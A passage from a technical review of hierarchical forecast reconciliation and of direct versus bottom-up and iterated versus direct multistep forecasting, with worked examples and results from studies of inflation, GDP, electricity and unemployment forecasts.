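Forecasters rarely know Σ, so they often replace it with something simpler. Ordinary least squares (OLS) reconciliation, which Hyndman and colleagues proposed in 2011, treats all the errors as uncorrelated and equally variable, and needs no past data. Structural scaling makes each series' error variance proportional to the number of bottom-level series it contains, so here it assumes a variance of 2 for the total and 1 for each component. Variance scaling uses the estimated variances and ignores the covariances. If the true variances are 2, 4 and 4, these choices give:

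| Method | Total | Components | Error variance of the total | Error variance of each component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 100 | 40 and 50 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Bottom-up | 90 | 40 and 50 | 8.00 | 4.00 |
| OLS | 96.7 | 43.3 and 53.3 | 1.78 | 2.44 |
| Structural scaling | 95 | 42.5 and 52.5 | 2.50 | 2.63 |
| Variance scaling (here the same as MinT) | 98 | 44 and 54 | 1.60 | 2.40 |

Structural scaling makes the total less accurate than its own base forecast, because it assumes the total is the hardest series to forecast when it is the easiest. OLS loses little accuracy here.

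Two further options also estimate the covariances. One uses the full sample covariance matrix of past errors. The other shrinks the estimated covariances toward zero and leaves the variances unchanged. With 30% shrinkage, for example, an estimated covariance of 3 becomes 2.1.

Wickramasuriya proves that if Σ is known and the base forecasts are unbiased, MinT's expected squared error for every series is no higher than that of the base forecast or OLS. This holds only on average. If the components turn out to be 39 and 49 and the total 88, the squared errors sum to 150 for MinT and 146 for the base forecasts. For OLS, the sum is never higher than for the base forecasts, whatever the outcome, and here it is about 113.

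### Reconciliation is forecast combination

The example contains two forecasts of the total. The direct forecast is 100, with an error variance of 2. The sum of the component forecasts is 90, with an error variance of 4 + 4 = 8. The two-forecast formula gives the direct forecast a weight of 8/10, so the optimal combination is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 90 = 98, which is also the reconciled total.

The first component also has two forecasts. Its base forecast is 40, with a variance of 4. Subtracting the second component's forecast from the total's gives 100 − 50 = 50, with a variance of 2 + 4 = 6. The optimal combination is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 50 = 44. The same calculation for the second component gives 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 60 = 54. The forecaster solved three combination problems separately, and the answers add up without further adjustment.

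Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation*, prove that this works in general. Take a total made up of regions A and B, where A consists of towns A1 and A2, and B of towns B1 and B2. The base forecasts imply four forecasts of A1:

- its own base forecast
- A minus A2
- the total minus A2, B1 and B2
- the total minus B and A2

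Any other forecast of A1 that the hierarchy implies is a linear combination of these. In general, each bottom-level series has one such candidate for every aggregate, plus its own base forecast.

Li and colleagues show that choosing a P with PS = I is the same as choosing weights that sum to one for the candidate forecasts of each bottom-level series. They also show that the best weights are Bates and Granger's, calculated separately for each series, and that adding up the combined forecasts gives exactly the MinT forecasts.

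The problems can be solved separately, even though MinT minimises the error variance over all levels together, because the optimal P minimises the variance of every series and every sum of series at the same time. When Σ is known, there is therefore no trade-off between accurate components and an accurate total.

Because of this equivalence, the forecast combination puzzle also arises in reconciliation, where the weights again depend on variances and covariances that the forecaster has to estimate. But the usual remedy, equal weights, doesn't work here, because the averaged components needn't sum to the averaged total. Averaging each component's two candidates gives 45 and 55, which sum to 100, while averaging the two forecasts of the total gives 95. The problem gets worse with more components. With ten components and a gap of 10, each component would rise by 5, half the gap, and their sum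 would rise by 50.

### Several forecasters with different coverage

So far each series has had one base forecast, but an organisation may have several forecasters who cover different series. One bank might forecast GDP and all its components, and another only GDP and investment. Cobb's work on output and prices also combines forecasts of aggregates with forecasts of their components.

Girolimetto and Di Fonzo extend MinT to this case. They stack all the available forecasts in one list and use a matrix K of zeros and ones to record which series each forecast is for. The formula becomes

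P = (S′K′Σ⁻¹KS)⁻¹S′K′Σ⁻¹

which is MinT with KS in place of S. Σ now covers the errors of all the forecasts. A forecaster who skips a series simply has no row for it, so there is no need to fill in missing forecasts.

Suppose a second forecaster in the example predicts only the first component, at 46, with an uncorrelated error of variance 4. Averaging the two forecasts of that component gives 43, with an error variance of 2, and the gap shrinks to 7. Dividing the gap in the ratio 2:2:4 gives a total of 98.25 and components of 44.75 and 53.5. The new forecast also changes the second component, even though it covered only the first.

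In this case, combining first and then reconciling gives the same result as doing both at once. If errors are correlated across series, doing both at once is at least as accurate in theory. In practice the full Σ is very large, so Girolimetto and Di Fonzo recommend estimating the correlations within each forecaster's errors and setting those between forecasters to zero.

They simulated a seven-series hierarchy with 4, 10 or 20 forecasters and 50, 100 or 200 past observations, under six sets of assumptions. The recommended version ranked first in 51 of the 54 cases when everyone forecast every series, and in 50 when coverage was incomplete. With complete coverage, its mean absolute error was between 0.5% and 11% lower than that of equal weights. Under the first set of assumptions with 50 observations, the reduction was 9.5% with four forecasters but only 2.6% with 20, presumably because averaging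 20 forecasts already removes most of their individual noise. The simulation also made each forecaster's noise independent of the others', which favors a method that ignores correlations between forecasters.

The gains on real data were smaller. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo forecast 23 series of daily Australian electricity generation with three models, up to seven days ahead. The errors below are relative to equal-weight averages of the three models, which don't add up:

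| Method | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 1.033 | 1.039 |
| Best single model, reconciled with MinT | 1.024 | 1.026 |
| Average the models, then reconcile | 0.993 | 0.989 |
| Reconcile each model, then average | 0.992 | 0.986 |
| Joint coherent combination | 0.984 | 0.981 |

Using several models mattered more than the exact method of reconciling them. The joint method was less than 1% better than reconciling each model's forecasts and then averaging them. Its advantage was greatest one day ahead, where it cut the squared error by 5% relative to equal weights. From five to seven days ahead, reconciling and then averaging had the lower squared error. That simpler method is a reasonable choice, but it can be used only if every forecaster covers every series.

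### A large Σ is hard to estimate

A hierarchy of 23 series has 276 error variances and covariances, and one of 112 series has 6,328. If there are more series than past errors for each series, the sample covariance matrix has no inverse, so the MinT formula can't use it. *Rediscovering Bottom-Up* (2024) raises this as a key difficulty, especially for complex hierarchies and long horizons.

*Hierarchical Forecast Reconciliation for Urban Rail Transit Demand Prediction under Operational Disruptions* (2026) describes shrinkage as the general recommendation for large hierarchies, and Wickramasuriya's simulations support it. With 43 series, positively correlated errors and 100 observations, reconciliation reduced the overall mean squared error by 17.3% with shrinkage, 15.1% with the full sample covariance matrix, 14.0% with variances alone and 4.3% with OLS. Using variances alone therefore achieved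 about four fifths of the gain from shrinkage. With 300 observations, the reduction was 19.5% with the full sample matrix and 13.0% with variances alone, so covariances help more when there are enough data to estimate them.

For longer horizons, forecasters usually estimate Σ from one-step errors and assume that all its entries grow at the same rate. A common growth rate doesn't change P, which depends only on relative accuracy. But suppose the entries grow at different rates, so that a year ahead the variances in the example are 20 for the total and 10 for each component. The one-step weight of 0.8 on the direct forecast then gives the reconciled total an error variance of 13.6, compared with 10 for the best weight of 0.5.

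Li and colleagues tested several estimates of Σ on the same electricity hierarchy and on 63 series of Australian unemployment by state and length of job search. Their own estimate shrinks the covariances toward a pattern in which one common factor drives all the errors, instead of toward zero. The table shows root mean squared errors:

| Method | Electricity, total | Electricity, all series | Unemployment, total | Unemployment, all series |
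|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 18.24 | 11.58 | 115.57 | 24.84 |
| Bottom-up | 23.50 | 12.12 | 197.33 | 31.56 |
| OLS | 18.20 | 11.39 | 127.69 | 22.95 |
| MinT, sample Σ | 18.33 | 11.16 | 139.84 | 24.14 |
| MinT, shrinkage toward zero | 18.18 | 11.09 | 148.79 | 24.74 |
| MinT, shrinkage toward one factor | 18.18 | 11.08 | 130.71 | 22.60 |

Reconciliation usually improved the forecasts as a set, but it did little to improve the forecasts of the totals. It left the error for total electricity generation almost unchanged and raised the error for total unemployment by between 10% and 29%. A forecaster who needed only total unemployment would have done better to keep the direct forecast.

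MinT can't make any series worse on average when Σ is known and the base forecasts are unbiased. Either at least one of those assumptions failed or the result was bad luck. The sum of the component forecasts was very inaccurate, and weights estimated from past one-step errors may have given it too much influence on forecasts up to 12 months ahead. The test also covered only the last fifth of a sample that ended in July 2023, so the earlier error patterns may have changed after the pandemic.

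Another remedy, suggested by treating the problem as forecast combination, is to stabilise the weights directly. Li and colleagues estimated each series' weights separately and shrank them toward equality, tuning the amount of shrinkage on held-out data. This reduced the overall unemployment error from 24.14 to 22.62 with the sample Σ, but only from 22.60 to 22.34 with the factor-based Σ. Equal weights perform poorly here, but shrinking slightly toward them can evidently still reduce noise.

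### Base forecasts may be biased

Reconciliation spreads bias as well as information. If the forecast of the total in the example is too high by 5 on average and the component forecasts are unbiased, MinT leaves the total too high by 4 and makes each component too high by 2. Each component's error variance falls from 4 to 2.4, but its mean squared error rises from 4 to 2.4 + 2² = 6.4.

Panagiotelis and colleagues, whose work Wickramasuriya reviews, suggest correcting each base forecast for its past average error before reconciling. This works if the bias is stable. It doesn't help with forecasts that are right on average but miss information in the other series.

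Nguyen and colleagues argue that this second problem is almost universal. MinT's theory assumes that the base forecast errors can't be predicted from the history of any of the series, yet most studies forecast each series from its own past alone. MinT also adjusts forecasts only when the parts don't add up to the total. If the base forecasts were 90 for the total and 40 and 50 for the parts, it would leave them unchanged, even if past errors showed that all three were usually too low.

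One proposal is to drop the condition PS = I and regress each series on the base forecasts of all the series. The forecasts still add up because every equation has the same predictors. In a simulation with two components, one of the component forecasts used information that the other forecasts lacked. The sum of the mean squared errors was 7.78 for the base forecasts, 7.51 for OLS, 4.34 for MinT and 3.95 for the regression, which was about equal to the theoretical minimum of 4. When every forecast used only its own series' past, the gains were only 0.4% for MinT and 1.3% for the regression.

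Those simulations used the true weights or very long samples. In Wickramasuriya's simulation with 43 series and 100 observations, an unpenalised version of the regression reduced squared error by 87.5% on past data but raised it by 9.2% on new data when errors were positively correlated.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore penalise large coefficients. They tested this on 112 monthly series of Australian tourism, starting with 120 months of data. With ARIMA base forecasts, the best version reduced the squared error for the national total by 6.3% over horizons of up to a year, while the standard methods barely reduced it. Averaged over all the series, the best version reduced the error by more than 10%. They compared several versions on the same test data, so some of the best version's advantage may be luck. Still, the result suggests that reconciliation helps a total most when it adds information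 that the direct forecast lacks.

### Adjustments from distant series are hard to explain

Li and colleagues give the example of a sales forecast for bottled water in one store. Reconciliation may change this forecast because of forecasts for unrelated products or distant regions, and a store manager may reasonably ask why. Planners who can't explain an adjustment may not trust it.

They reply that the reconciled forecast is a weighted average of several forecasts of bottled water in that store, so the planner can list the candidates and their weights. The list is clear in a small hierarchy, but it grows quickly. Each bottom-level series in the 23-series electricity hierarchy already has nine candidates, and a retailer with 500 category and regional totals would have 501 for every product. Many of these are a total minus the forecasts for a long list of other products, and some may have negative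 weights.

A diagonal Σ makes the explanation simpler because, with one total and its components, each forecast absorbs a share of the gap proportional to its error variance. The planner can tell the manager that the product forecasts added up to 1,000 units less than the store forecast, and that bottled water absorbed 2% of the gap because it accounts for 2% of the combined error variance.

However, some influence from other products is unavoidable. If the forecast for the second component in the worked example rises from 50 to 60, the reconciled forecast for the first falls from 44 to 40, because the base forecasts now add up to the forecast of the total. Among methods that satisfy PS = I, only bottom-up leaves every component forecast unchanged, and it does so by ignoring the forecast of the total.

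## What comparisons on inflation, output and consumption found

Theory alone can't settle whether to add up component forecasts or forecast the total directly, because the answer depends on how accurately the forecaster can estimate each model. Economists have compared the two methods on real data for decades, mostly on inflation, with conflicting results. In the studies below, the errors from adding up component forecasts range from less than half to more than twice the size of the errors from forecasting the total directly.

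Some studies report mean squared errors and others report root mean squared errors (RMSEs). All the figures here use RMSEs. Unless stated otherwise, a ratio is the bottom-up forecast's RMSE divided by the direct forecast's, so a ratio below 1 means that adding up component forecasts was more accurate.

### Euro-area inflation by type of product

The euro area's consumer price index has five main components: unprocessed food, processed food, industrial goods, energy and services. Hubrich (2003), in *Forecasting euro area inflation*, forecast each one with linear time-series models and added up the results. This did not necessarily improve forecasts of annual inflation 12 months ahead.

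Hendry and Hubrich extended the comparison in 2006, using monthly data from 1992 and forecasts made between January 1998 and December 2000. They also tried their mixed method, which puts past values of the total and its components into one model. The table gives each method's RMSE relative to an autoregression of total inflation:

| Method | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up each component's average past inflation | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
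| Add up separate autoregressions | 1.01 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| Add up forecasts from one vector autoregression of the five components | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.89 |
| Mixed, all components | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| Mixed, statistically selected variables | 0.98 | 1.08 | 1.12 |

Among the bottom-up forecasts, the simplest did best at 12 months and the one with the most coefficients did worst, which suggests that estimation error was the main problem. The earliest forecasts used only 73 months of data, and each equation of the vector autoregression had 11 coefficients. Choosing the number of lags by a different rule raised the direct autoregression's 12-month error by 24%, which made it slightly less accurate than the sum of component autoregressions whose lags were chosen by the same rule.

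Hubrich attributes the poor bottom-up results partly to unexpected shocks that pushed several components in the same direction, though a direct forecast misses such shocks too. The test was also short, since its 36 overlapping year-ahead forecasts cover only about three separate years.

With later data and different models, the gap almost disappeared. *Weigh(t)ing the basket* (Chalmovianský, Porqueddu and Sokol, 2020) compared a joint model of the five components with a model of the total, using 56 datasets as they were available to forecasters between June 2005 and March 2019. Both were Bayesian vector autoregressions, which limit estimation error by pulling the coefficients toward those of a simple random walk. The component model needed this restriction because each equation had 183 coefficients and the earliest dataset covered about 100 months. The ratio was 0.98 one month ahead, 0.96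 at three months, 0.99 at a year and 1.02 at three years, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

Part of the reason may be that the two models were so similar. Both included energy prices, one of the most volatile components, and used the same assumptions about their future values. The direct model was therefore close to Hendry and Hubrich's mixed method, and the comparison mainly tested whether splitting up the rest of the index helps.

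For individual countries, component models did much better one month ahead, with ratios of 0.38 in the Netherlands, 0.49 in Spain, 0.53 in Italy, 0.73 in Germany and 0.76 in France. At 12 months, all five ratios were between 0.94 and 1.01. The components were the same, so it is unclear why the one-month advantage was so large in every country and almost absent for the euro area.

Chalmovianský and colleagues also found that separate models for each component always did worse than the joint model, as one would expect if links between components matter. The direct model gave better probability forecasts up to 18 months ahead, although in earlier studies they cite for the United States, Poland and several other countries, component forecasts did better on this measure. The choice of method mattered less than the information available. Three months ahead, the component model's error was 53% higher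 than that of European Central Bank staff, who used the same assumptions but had more data and could apply judgement.

Other studies of euro-area inflation favour forecasting from components. *Econometric modelling for short-term inflation forecasting in the euro area* reports more accurate forecasts of total inflation from component models with cointegration restrictions, which keep related price series from drifting apart. Bermingham and D'Agostino (2014), whose work Chalmovianský and colleagues review, found clear gains from using components in the euro area and the United States, and suggested that short samples explain the inconclusive results elsewhere.

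### Adding up countries

A euro-area total can also be split by country. Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2000), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting in the Euro Area*, used data from 1982 to 1997 for the 11 original members, or seven of them for GDP. They fitted an autoregression with two lags to each country and to the area total, and forecast the period from 1993 to mid-1997. The table gives the error of the summed country forecasts relative to the direct forecast:

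| Horizon | Inflation | Unemployment | Industrial production | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 2 quarters | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 4 quarters | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 1.04 |

Adding up country forecasts was more accurate than forecasting the total directly in 10 of the 12 cases, and in eight of nine cases with monthly data. A direct model would lose no information if the countries had the same coefficients. Marcellino and colleagues tested this condition and strongly rejected it for almost every model and variable.

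For unemployment and industrial production, the gains were larger at longer horizons. This may be because the targets, the future level of unemployment and the cumulative growth of production, can drift without returning to a fixed average.

More complicated models often did much worse. For GDP four quarters ahead, adding up forecasts from a vector autoregression for each country gave more than twice the error of the simple direct autoregression. A vector autoregression of the area totals did even worse.

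The test period contained only four non-overlapping four-quarter forecasts, so a single unusual year could account for much of the improvement in the unemployment forecasts. Benalal and co-authors (2004) reached a different conclusion for inflation in four large euro-area countries. According to Chalmovianský and colleagues, Benalal's team found that adding up countries didn't improve short-range forecasts but adding up product components did, and that direct forecasts did better at longer horizons.

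### Inflation in the United States

Hendry and Hubrich's 2006 study also covered US consumer prices, split into food, industrial goods, services and energy. In forecasts for 1998 to 2004, adding component data to models of the total improved accuracy only one month ahead when the data started in 1990. With data starting in 1980, it also improved accuracy 12 months ahead, whether the models used a single component or factors (common movements estimated from all the components).

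Twelve months ahead, every model, including the autoregression of the total, was more accurate when estimated on the shorter sample. In the longer sample, component data improved on a benchmark that the older data had made worse, so the improvement may not mean that component data become useful once the sample is long enough. A forecaster interested only in year-ahead accuracy would have done better to start the sample in 1990 and leave the components out.

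Hendry and Hubrich (2011) report that forecasts of US inflation before and after 1984, around when inflation became much less volatile, support their theory. Models that included factors estimated from the components had lower errors than an autoregression of the total. This is evidence for the mixed method, but it doesn't imply that forecasters should model each component and add up the results.

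### Brazilian inflation with machine learning

If estimation error is the main obstacle to using components, methods designed for many predictors should help. Boaretto and Medeiros (2023) tested this in *Forecasting inflation using disaggregates and machine learning*, using monthly Brazilian data from 2004 to June 2022, with forecasts starting in January 2014. They forecast total inflation directly and by adding up forecasts for three broad categories, nine groups or 19 subgroups. The predictors included past prices, 89 other variables and the Focus survey, in which Brazil's central bank collects experts' inflation forecasts.

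The table gives errors for inflation over 12 months, relative to the survey's median forecast:

| Method | Direct | 3 categories | 9 groups | 19 subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 0.987 | 1.050 | 1.067 | 1.318 |
| Adaptive LASSO | 0.961 | 0.903 | 0.954 | 1.005 |
| Complete subset regression | 0.970 | 0.952 | 0.900 | 0.974 |
| Random forest | 0.918 | 0.923 | 0.955 | 0.974 |
| Average of methods and survey | 0.935 | 0.950 | 0.961 | 1.029 |

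The adaptive LASSO is a regression that shrinks coefficients and drops weak predictors. Complete subset regression averages many small regressions, here with four predictors each. A random forest averages many decision trees.

Autoregressions became steadily less accurate as the number of components rose. Machine learning methods lost less accuracy, and two of the methods did best with a moderate number of components. Boaretto and Medeiros credit the random forest on nine groups with the best 12-month forecast, but their table shows that complete subset regression was better. The best result was selected from more than 30 combinations of method and level of detail, so some of its advantage is probably luck.

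The ranking also changed with the horizon. For the next month, the best direct model had a ratio to the survey of 0.927, and the best component-based model had 0.978. Direct models had an advantage there because the survey variable, the main predictor at the shortest horizon, covers only total inflation. Five months ahead, the adaptive LASSO did better using three categories (0.948) than forecasting total inflation directly (0.989). At 11 months, random forests were best and the level of detail hardly mattered, with ratios between 0.909 and 0.921.

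Over 12 months, the adaptive LASSO's advantage from using components came entirely from the pandemic period. Before March 2020, its ratio to the survey was 1.136 for the direct forecast and 1.168 with three categories, and from then on the ratios were 0.879 and 0.769. The random forest showed the same reversal. The later period covers only 28 months, so the evidence for components comes from little more than two separate years, both very unusual.

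Better component forecasts didn't always produce a better forecast of total inflation. Over all horizons, the random forest's errors were 17% lower than an autoregression's for non-tradable goods and services and 15% lower for tradable ones, but 3% higher for prices that the government regulates or monitors. Yet adding up its forecasts for these categories gave a slightly worse 12-month forecast of total inflation than using it to forecast the total directly.

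Boaretto and Medeiros contrast their results with a study by Araujo and Gaglianone, also from 2023, which used several machine-learning methods to forecast Brazilian inflation from four categories and found no benefit from adding up the category forecasts. The results may differ partly because the two studies divided the index differently.

### Output in France, Germany and the United Kingdom

Cobb forecast GDP directly, from 12 production components, and from five expenditure components. The data covered 1991 to 2014. Forecasts began in 2001, and each estimate used ten years of data. At each level, Cobb used eight models, ranging from a random walk to large Bayesian vector autoregressions. The first three columns of figures give the median model's error, and the last gives the error of an equal-weight combination of all the forecasts. All errors are relative to that of a direct random-walk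 forecast of growth.

| Country and horizon | Direct | Production | Expenditure | Joint combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1 quarter | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| France, 4 quarters | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Germany, 1 quarter | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Germany, 4 quarters | 1.06 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| UK, 1 quarter | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| UK, 4 quarters | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

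The level of detail made little difference, except for the UK one quarter ahead, where direct forecasts were clearly better. Combining all three approaches beat the median model of each approach in every row except that one.

The joint combination also adjusts the components so that they add up to the combined total. With this adjustment, its GDP forecasts were about as accurate as an ordinary average of the same forecasts. With equal weights, the component errors ranged from 3% lower to 4% higher than those of the best single model, which a forecaster couldn't have identified in advance. The main benefit was therefore a consistent and fairly accurate breakdown of GDP.

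### Household consumption

All these comparisons apply the same kind of model to every component, but different components may need different models. Grant and colleagues (2019) gave the clearest example at the World Statistics Congress. They forecast nine components of household consumption, such as food, fuels and lubricants, and electricity and gas, up to three years ahead. Their models included autoregressions, models with relative prices and time trends, and the almost ideal demand system, a standard set of equations for how households divide their spending.

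Autoregressions did better than models with trends and relative prices over short horizons, but worse over long ones. Three years ahead, a relative-price model with linear trends beat a combination weighted by past performance for five of the nine components. At the longer horizons, the combination still did much better than autoregressions and always beat an equally weighted combination.

A bottom-up forecaster could use this by giving each component its own model at each horizon. But with nine components and four horizons, that means choosing 36 models, and some of them will have performed best only by chance. Combining the models with weights that vary by component and horizon is a safer way to use the same information.

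Some prices are also easier to forecast than others. *Enhancing Policy Insights*, which covers euro-area inflation and 12 components from 2000 to 2023, reports that health and education prices were relatively easy to forecast and that restaurant and hotel prices were among the hardest. Recurrent neural networks, which process a series in order, consistently beat random forests in that study, although random forests were the best method for long horizons in Brazil.

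### What sorts the results

The most convincing reason to use components is that their dynamics differ. The clearest bottom-up gains came from adding up forecasts for individual European countries, whose coefficients differed and whose models needed few parameters. But different dynamics help only if the forecaster can estimate them. Euro-area product prices also behave very differently from one another, yet the vector autoregression used to model their links in the 1990s did worst.

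Whether a sample is long enough therefore depends on the number of components and how strongly the method limits its coefficients. Twenty years of data may be plenty for three components but too little for 19. Using many components can still help, as three studies cited by Boaretto and Medeiros found. But in Li and colleagues' tests on Australian electricity and unemployment, adding up the most detailed forecasts made both totals much less accurate.

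Common shocks don't consistently favour either approach. Direct forecasts did better in the euro area when shocks hit several prices at once in the late 1990s, and again for a few years around 2011. In Brazil, components became more useful during the pandemic. A possible explanation, which none of these studies tested directly, is that components add little information when a shock moves all prices together, but more when it also changes relative prices.

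The effect of the horizon depends on the series and on what forecasters know. For inflation in individual European countries, component models had their largest advantage one month ahead, as theory would suggest. In Brazil, a survey of total inflation reversed this pattern. For European unemployment and industrial production, the advantage was largest a year ahead.

### What a decisive comparison would hold fixed

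Studies of similar data reach different results partly because they differ in several ways at once. Hubrich's work and the later euro-area study differ in period, predictors, estimation method and assumptions about energy prices, and any of these could help explain why the gap is smaller in the later study.

A decisive comparison would hold these fixed, along with the inflation measure and the rule for choosing lags, and change only the level of detail. It would give the component models and the direct model the same information, including past component prices and any surveys. It would also include the mixed method, to separate the value of component data from the value of forecasting each component. Repeating the test with 10, 20 and 30 years of data, and with 3, 10 and 50 components of the same index, would separate the effect of sample length from the effect of detail.

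The test would also need many more outcomes than any one country can provide. Suppose one method's RMSE is 5% lower than the other's, and their errors are normal with a correlation of 0.95. A one-sided test at the 5% level would then need about 106 independent outcomes to have an even chance of detecting the difference. That is about nine years of one-month forecasts, but more than a century of non-overlapping annual ones. For year-ahead forecasts, economists would have to run the same test on the price indices of many countries. Global shocks affect these indices together, so even 30 countries would provide far fewer than 30 independent results a year.

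## Forecasting a cumulative quantity in one step or period by period

A forecaster can also split a total over several periods into the periods themselves. Growth over the next year, for example, can be forecast in three ways. An iterated forecast uses a model that predicts one quarter ahead. The forecaster feeds each prediction back into the model as if it were data to predict the following quarter, then adds up the four quarters. A direct forecast uses a single model fitted to total growth over all four quarters. A path-average forecast uses a separate model for each quarter and averages the results.

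Suppose quarterly growth follows an autoregression with a coefficient of 0.5 and is now 2 points above its average. Iterating the autoregression gives growth of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 points above average over the next four quarters, a total of 1.875 points. A regression of four-quarter growth on current growth should find a coefficient of about 0.94, which gives the same total. Four separate regressions, one for each quarter, should find coefficients of about 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.06, which add up to 0.94. In this simple case, the three methods differ only in how well they estimate the same forecast.

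### The case for iterating

Iteration requires estimating only one coefficient here, and every pair of neighbouring quarters helps to estimate it. The direct regression uses overlapping four-quarter totals, which contain less independent information. If the shocks have a variance of 1, the forecast of the four-quarter total has an error variance of 9.83 when the coefficient is known. Estimation from T quarters adds about 10.6/T to the mean squared error of the iterated forecast and 20.0/T to that of the direct one. With 40 quarters, the mean squared errors are 10.1 for the iterated forecast and 10.3 for the direct one, a difference of only about 2%.

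The iterated forecast can lose by more if the model is wrong. In the earlier example, the total is made up of a persistent component, with a coefficient of 0.9, and white noise. A one-lag autoregression of this total has a coefficient of 0.76, because the noise weakens the correlation between consecutive values. After 12 iterations, the forecast keeps only 0.035 of today's deviation from average, while the best forecast from today's value would keep 0.24. To forecast the sum of the next 12 months, the iterated method multiplies today's deviation by 2.99 when it should multiply it by 5.43. With enough data, a direct regression gives 5.43. The error variance for the 12-month sum is 348 with the direct forecast and 385 with the iterated one, or 11% more.

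The noise in this example acts like measurement error. *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (2025) likewise finds that direct forecasts tend to do better when measurement noise dominates, and iterated forecasts when shocks to the underlying process are larger.

A forecaster can also correct the model and keep forecasting period by period. The best forecast of this total relies mainly on its last three values, so an autoregression with three or four lags would remove most of the bias.

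Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, tested both approaches on 170 monthly US series from 1959 to 2002, with forecasts starting in 1979 for most of them. For series that they modelled in changes, the direct target was the cumulative change over the whole horizon. The table gives the average ratio of the direct forecast's mean squared error to the iterated forecast's, so a figure above 1 favours iteration:

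| Series and number of lags | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, wages and money, 4 lags | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Prices, wages and money, 12 lags | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| All other series, 4 lags | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| All other series, 12 lags | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.11 |

Direct forecasts clearly helped only for prices, wages and money, and only when the models had few lags. A year ahead, switching to direct forecasts cut the error for these series by 13%, but staying with iterated forecasts and using 12 lags cut it by 20%. Marcellino and colleagues found signs that these series have a long memory, which four lags can't capture. For the other series, direct forecasts got worse as the horizon lengthened, as one would expect if their main problem was estimation error.

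Sample length matters for the same reason. *Variable Selection, Estimation and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems* (Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann, 2010) found that the best method for the same 170 series depended on the amount of data. Among models that used only a series' own past, iteration did best on average at every horizon when each estimate used 10 years of data. With 20 years, a version of the direct method did best at three and six months, and iteration did best at one and two years. In the paper's simulations, the direct method did best only when the one-step model was badly wrong.

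Iteration becomes impractical with many predictors, because the forecaster has to forecast the predictors too. If an equation uses this month's oil price to forecast next month's inflation, forecasting inflation one month further ahead requires a forecast of next month's oil price. Pesaran and Smith (2024), in *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns*, give this as the reason forecasters with many predictors usually fit a different model for each horizon. Volatility forecasters do the same on a smaller scale. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) iterates its five plain econometric models but fits three others separately at each horizon, because those three use extra variables that they can't forecast.

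### When one model and many models agree

Economists used to treat the choice between a direct and a path-average forecast as unimportant, because under least squares the two are identical. Let the matrix Z hold the past values of the predictors, and let the vector y_j hold the outcomes j periods later. Least squares multiplies each y_j by the same matrix, so it makes no difference whether the forecaster averages the outcomes before or after fitting:

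(1/h) Σ Z(Z′Z)⁻¹Z′y_j = Z(Z′Z)⁻¹Z′ [(1/h) Σ y_j]

The left side is the path average of h separate regressions, and the right side is one regression on the average outcome. Marcellino and colleagues mention this equality in a footnote. It holds only if every period uses the same predictors and sample. In practice the samples differ slightly, because the latest data include one-month-ahead outcomes but not yet 12-month totals.

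The equality breaks down once the forecaster shrinks the coefficients. Ridge regression penalises large coefficients, and a penalty λ_j changes the formula for period j to

Z(Z′Z + λ_jI)⁻¹Z′y_j

Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues point out in *Macroeconomic Data Transformations Matter* (2021) that the two approaches still coincide if the penalty λ_j is the same for every period and the direct model uses that value too. But forecasters usually choose the penalty by testing it on held-out data, which will lead to different penalties for different periods.

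Suppose there are two uncorrelated predictors, past growth and an interest rate, each with a sum of squares of 100. Past growth affects only the first month, with a coefficient of 0.6, and the interest rate affects only the second, with a coefficient of 0.2. The forecaster uses a light penalty of 25 for the first month, where the signal is strong, and a penalty of 100 for the second. The coefficients for average growth over the two months are then:

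| Method | Past growth | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, direct or path average | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Path average, penalties of 25 and 100 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Direct, penalty of 25 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Direct, penalty of 100 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

A single penalty shrinks both coefficients in the same proportion, so no direct ridge regression can reproduce the path average.

The methods differ more when the model also selects its predictors, as the LASSO and tree-based methods do. If 25 predictors matter for each month and none matters for more than one month, a model of the 12-month average needs 300 predictors, while each monthly model needs only 25. Each predictor is also harder to detect in the regression for the average, because its effect is divided by 12 while averaging independent monthly errors divides their standard deviation only by the square root of 12. A t-statistic of 4 in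 the monthly regression therefore falls to about 1.2, and the selection method will probably drop the predictor.

Granger's argument about common factors supports direct forecasts instead, as Goulet Coulombe and colleagues note. A predictor with a small effect in every month might have a t-statistic of 1 in each monthly regression but 3.5 in the regression for the 12-month average, so only the direct model would keep it. Path averaging should therefore help when different predictors matter at different horizons, and direct forecasts should help when the same predictors have weak effects at every horizon.

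### What path averaging gained

To test this, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues forecast ten monthly US indicators from January 1980 to December 2017, using data that began in 1960. The targets were average growth (or the average change, for unemployment) over the next 1, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 24 months. They compared three penalised or boosted linear methods, random forests and boosted trees with two benchmarks, an autoregression and a standard factor model. Each machine learning method could draw on 16 sets of predictors, and they produced both direct and path-average forecasts throughout.

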